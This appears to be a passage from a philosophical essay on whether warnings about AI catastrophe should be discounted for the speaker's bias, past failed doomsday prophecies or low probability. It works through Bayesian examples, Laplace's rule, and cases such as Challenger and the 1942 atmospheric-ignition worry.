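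Vavova imagines an experiment in which people read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and find the data convincing. They then receive an email saying that half of them saw hidden images that made them misread the data. None of them can dismiss the email by saying that the data were convincing, because the data would also look convincing to someone who had misread them. The experimenter might have seen such images too, but has no reason to think so. Vavova concludes that people need not revise a belief merely because it could be mistaken, but should revise it if they have evidence that it is likely to be.

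Her rule is that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken. That reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. She doesn't require people to prove that they are reliable before they believe anything, since hardly any belief would meet that standard.

By this standard, the accusation "you only say that for attention" shouldn't trouble Greta much, because it is only a claim about what might be true. She would have more reason to worry if a study found that half of all researchers who appeared on television raised their p(doom) afterwards without new evidence.

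Greta would also have reason to worry if her history resembled Cohen's. Suppose two equally good laboratories offered her jobs, and she picked one because it was near the sea. Most of her colleagues there fear a catastrophe, and after a few years she does too. The researcher who took the other job works among people who think the idea is absurd, and now agrees with them. Both should become less sure of their views. Greta could reasonably stay confident if she knew that the other laboratory punished dissent, but not just because she thinks its staff are wrong about AI.

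According to Vavova, White argues that such cases are really about disagreement. In White's view, Cohen should worry because able people at Harvard reached a different conclusion, and Cohen's reasons for choosing Oxford add nothing to that worry. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed an entire population, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. This dispute makes little practical difference to beliefs about AI, because specialists disagree openly.

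Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. He argues that this knowledge can still give a person reason to act on the worry. For Greta, this might mean asking a well-informed sceptic to look for mistakes in her argument.

### What a biased warning is worth

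People who can't assess the arguments have to decide how much weight to give the person making them. Ballantyne (2015) notes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most beliefs come from what other people say, and that people often reject what they hear by accusing the speaker of bias. A listener can use Bayes's rule to work out how much that accusation should change their confidence in the claim.

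Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new technology is extremely dangerous. A disinterested expert would be 90 per cent likely to warn about it if the danger was real and 30 per cent likely if it wasn't. A status-seeker would be 95 per cent likely to warn if the danger was real and 80 per cent likely if it wasn't.

Out of 2,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 safe. The disinterested expert would warn about 90 of the dangerous ones and 570 of the safe ones, so 90 of his 660 warnings would be correct. After hearing one of these warnings, the listener should raise her estimate from 5 to about 14 per cent. The status-seeker would warn about 95 of the dangerous technologies and 1,520 of the safe ones. Only 95 of those 1,615 warnings would be correct, so after hearing one, she should raise her estimate to about 6 per cent.

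If the listener took the status-seeker for a disinterested expert and then discovered his motive, she should lower her estimate from 14 to 6 per cent. His warning is now nearly worthless as evidence, but she has no reason to go below the 5 per cent she started with. She should go lower only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, for example because someone was paying him to distract people from real dangers.

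If the listener got her starting estimate of 5 per cent from other status-seekers, she should discount their warnings too and lower that estimate. Showing that all the evidence for danger came from biased people would therefore weaken the case for danger more than showing that a single expert was biased. But a critic would still have to deal with test results and published arguments, which listeners don't have to take on trust.

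### The same discount for reassurance

Investors, executives and engineers who gain from public confidence in AI have a reason to call it safe, so listeners should discount their reassurances too. C.S. Lewis saw that people seldom apply this suspicion evenly. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that Bulverism is the attempt to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes. People who warn about AI can make this mistake when they say that sceptics are protecting their shares, just as easily as sceptics can when they say that those people want attention.

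The illustration can include a shareholder who would reassure people with a probability of 0.8 if the danger was real and 0.95 if it wasn't. Each speaker either warns or reassures, and the listener again starts at 5 per cent.

| Speaker | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 14% | 0.7% |
| Status-seeker | 6% | 1.3% |
| Shareholder | 17% | 4.2% |

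The shareholder's reassurance barely changes the listener's estimate, but his warning raises it more than the disinterested expert's does, because he would rarely give one without cause. For the same reason, people should take notice when someone who has built a reputation on warnings says a danger has passed. The table doesn't fit every shareholder. An executive who thinks frightening claims attract investors has a motive to warn, so his warnings are weaker evidence.

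Nobody appears to have measured whether the motives for alarm or for reassurance are stronger. More money depends on building AI than on warning about it, and it is more comfortable to believe that the future is safe. But someone whose whole career rests on warning of the danger may have more to lose by changing her mind than an engineer who could easily find other work. Some motives don't belong clearly to either group. Ng, for example, declares in The Batch that he strongly favours the AI community and open-source software, which he thinks exaggerated fears could harm.

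To judge a warning or a reassurance, a listener needs to know how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. The strength of the speaker's motive doesn't settle this. An auditor may badly want a client's accounts to look healthy and still report the truth because other people will check the figures.

If the motives on both sides were equally strong, they would cancel out as evidence, and the listener should keep her original estimate of the chance of catastrophe, 5 per cent in this example, rather than move to 50 per cent. She would then have to look at the arguments.

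### Failed prophecies of doom

Another argument from origins is that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, so fear of AI may be the latest version of an old story. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, mentions a list of more than 200 such predictions, most of them related to Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The essay compares warnings about AI with a religious pattern in which a corrupt world receives a prophecy, suffers, is nearly destroyed and is saved by a higher power before entering paradise. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

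The resemblance is weak evidence against the warnings. Thelot's own examples of the pattern include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. News of a real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the pattern just as well, but governments would be foolish to dismiss it as an old anxiety. The comparison also combines the views of opposing groups. The promise of paradise comes mainly from AI optimists, as Thelot acknowledges, and many people who warn about AI expect only destruction.

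The record of failure is a better argument than the resemblance. If 200 predictions of the end have failed, the next one should start with a low probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after *n* failures in a row, the chance of success next time is 1 in *n* + 2. After 200 failures, that is 1 in 202, about 0.5 per cent. A listener who started there and heard the disinterested expert's warning would end up at about 1.5 per cent instead of 14 per cent. The record can't refute a warning, but it can mean the warning needs much stronger evidence.

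One objection is that survivors only see failed predictions of extinction. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with one prophet who predicts that everyone there will die. If half the prophets were right, the people on the other 500 planets would see only failed predictions, just as they would if every prophet had been wrong.

The record is still some evidence despite this objection. The philosopher John Leslie describes a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen and survives. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, if each of 200 predictions had independently had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, humanity would have had less than one chance in a billion of surviving them all. Philosophers disagree, however, about how to reason from one's own survival. The objection doesn't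 apply to failed forecasts of smaller disasters, such as famines, because people would have survived those disasters and recorded them.

A more serious problem for the argument is that past prophecies rested on different evidence. Most of the predictions on Thelot's list came from scripture or religious tradition. Their failure shows that these are poor guides to when the world will end, but it is only weak evidence against forecasts based on what machines can do. Similarly, someone in 1900 could have listed centuries of failed attempts at powered flight, many by people who had copied the flapping of birds. That list would have been a poor basis for predicting whether the Wright brothers would succeed, because they tested their wings in a wind tunnel before they flew in 1903.

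Critics can answer that forecasts about AI also go well beyond the evidence, since nobody has seen the most feared systems. These forecasts may therefore belong with other speculative warnings about new technology. Nobody can work out how often such warnings come true, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Levy gives another reason to treat the cases differently. He accepts that people's fascination with the apocalypse is some reason for caution, because it may make apocalyptic predictions more attractive than they deserve to be. But he points out that Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation convinced few experts, and that almost no experts in the 1970s predicted an ice age. He thinks we should judge a prediction by how many experts accept it and whether they behave as if they do.

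Levy makes this reply on behalf of climate scientists, but warnings about AI catastrophe also seem to differ from most failed prophecies in how many experts support them. Hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction, though their number is weaker evidence if some signed because colleagues they respected had.

### How likely a danger must be to deserve attention

If Price is right that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, even a low starting probability may be too high to ignore. The 0.5 per cent from Laplace's rule is 50,000 times his aviation benchmark of one in 10 million. On his view, persuading everyone to ignore every biased warning about AI would not show that the danger is safe to ignore.

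Price borrows an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency department treats many people with healthy hearts as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real case could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Neither is irrational, since each sets its standard of proof by how bad a mistake would be.

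He also describes what happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and advised against launching. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The company's managers overruled the engineers, the seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned during the inquiry put the risk at about one in 100.

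Price infers that experts who want to set aside the danger from AI need a much stronger case than those who want others to examine it, and that they should allow for the possibility that they are wrong. That allowance can greatly raise a low estimate. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but accepts a 5 per cent chance that her worried colleagues' estimate of 20 per cent is right. The weighted average is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times her original estimate. A worried colleague who made the same allowance for the sceptic would only go from 20 to 19 per cent.

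*Pascal's mugging*, a story from philosophy, illustrates the objection that Price's principle would oblige people to investigate everything. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the money.

The objection has some force even with modest numbers. Suppose the money for an inquiry could save 800 lives elsewhere, and the inquiry would reduce a threat to all 8 billion people by 1%. If the threat is real, the inquiry would save 80 million lives on average, so it would be worth funding even if there were only a one in 100,000 chance that the threat is real. An inventive person could think of many dangers at least that likely, and no government could study them all.

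Price points to the high probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe, and also argues that people should rely on experts to pick out the serious dangers. Neither answer will convince someone who thinks those experts are biased, because the probabilities come from them too. But the critic would need to show that the bias is large enough to turn a negligible risk into one of several per cent, and that it affects even experts who would gain from saying AI is safe.

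Investigating a danger can also take little effort. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues judged the idea on the physics rather than on his motives or the failure of earlier predictions of doom. Hans Bethe did the calculations and found that it almost certainly couldn't happen, and a later report confirmed this in more detail.

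No similar calculation can settle the question for AI, so investigating it will cost more and may never produce a clear answer. Price's argument supports research and testing more strongly than it supports halting AI development, because a halt could also cause deaths if it delayed medical advances. The probability of catastrophe may therefore be high enough to justify research but too low to justify a halt.
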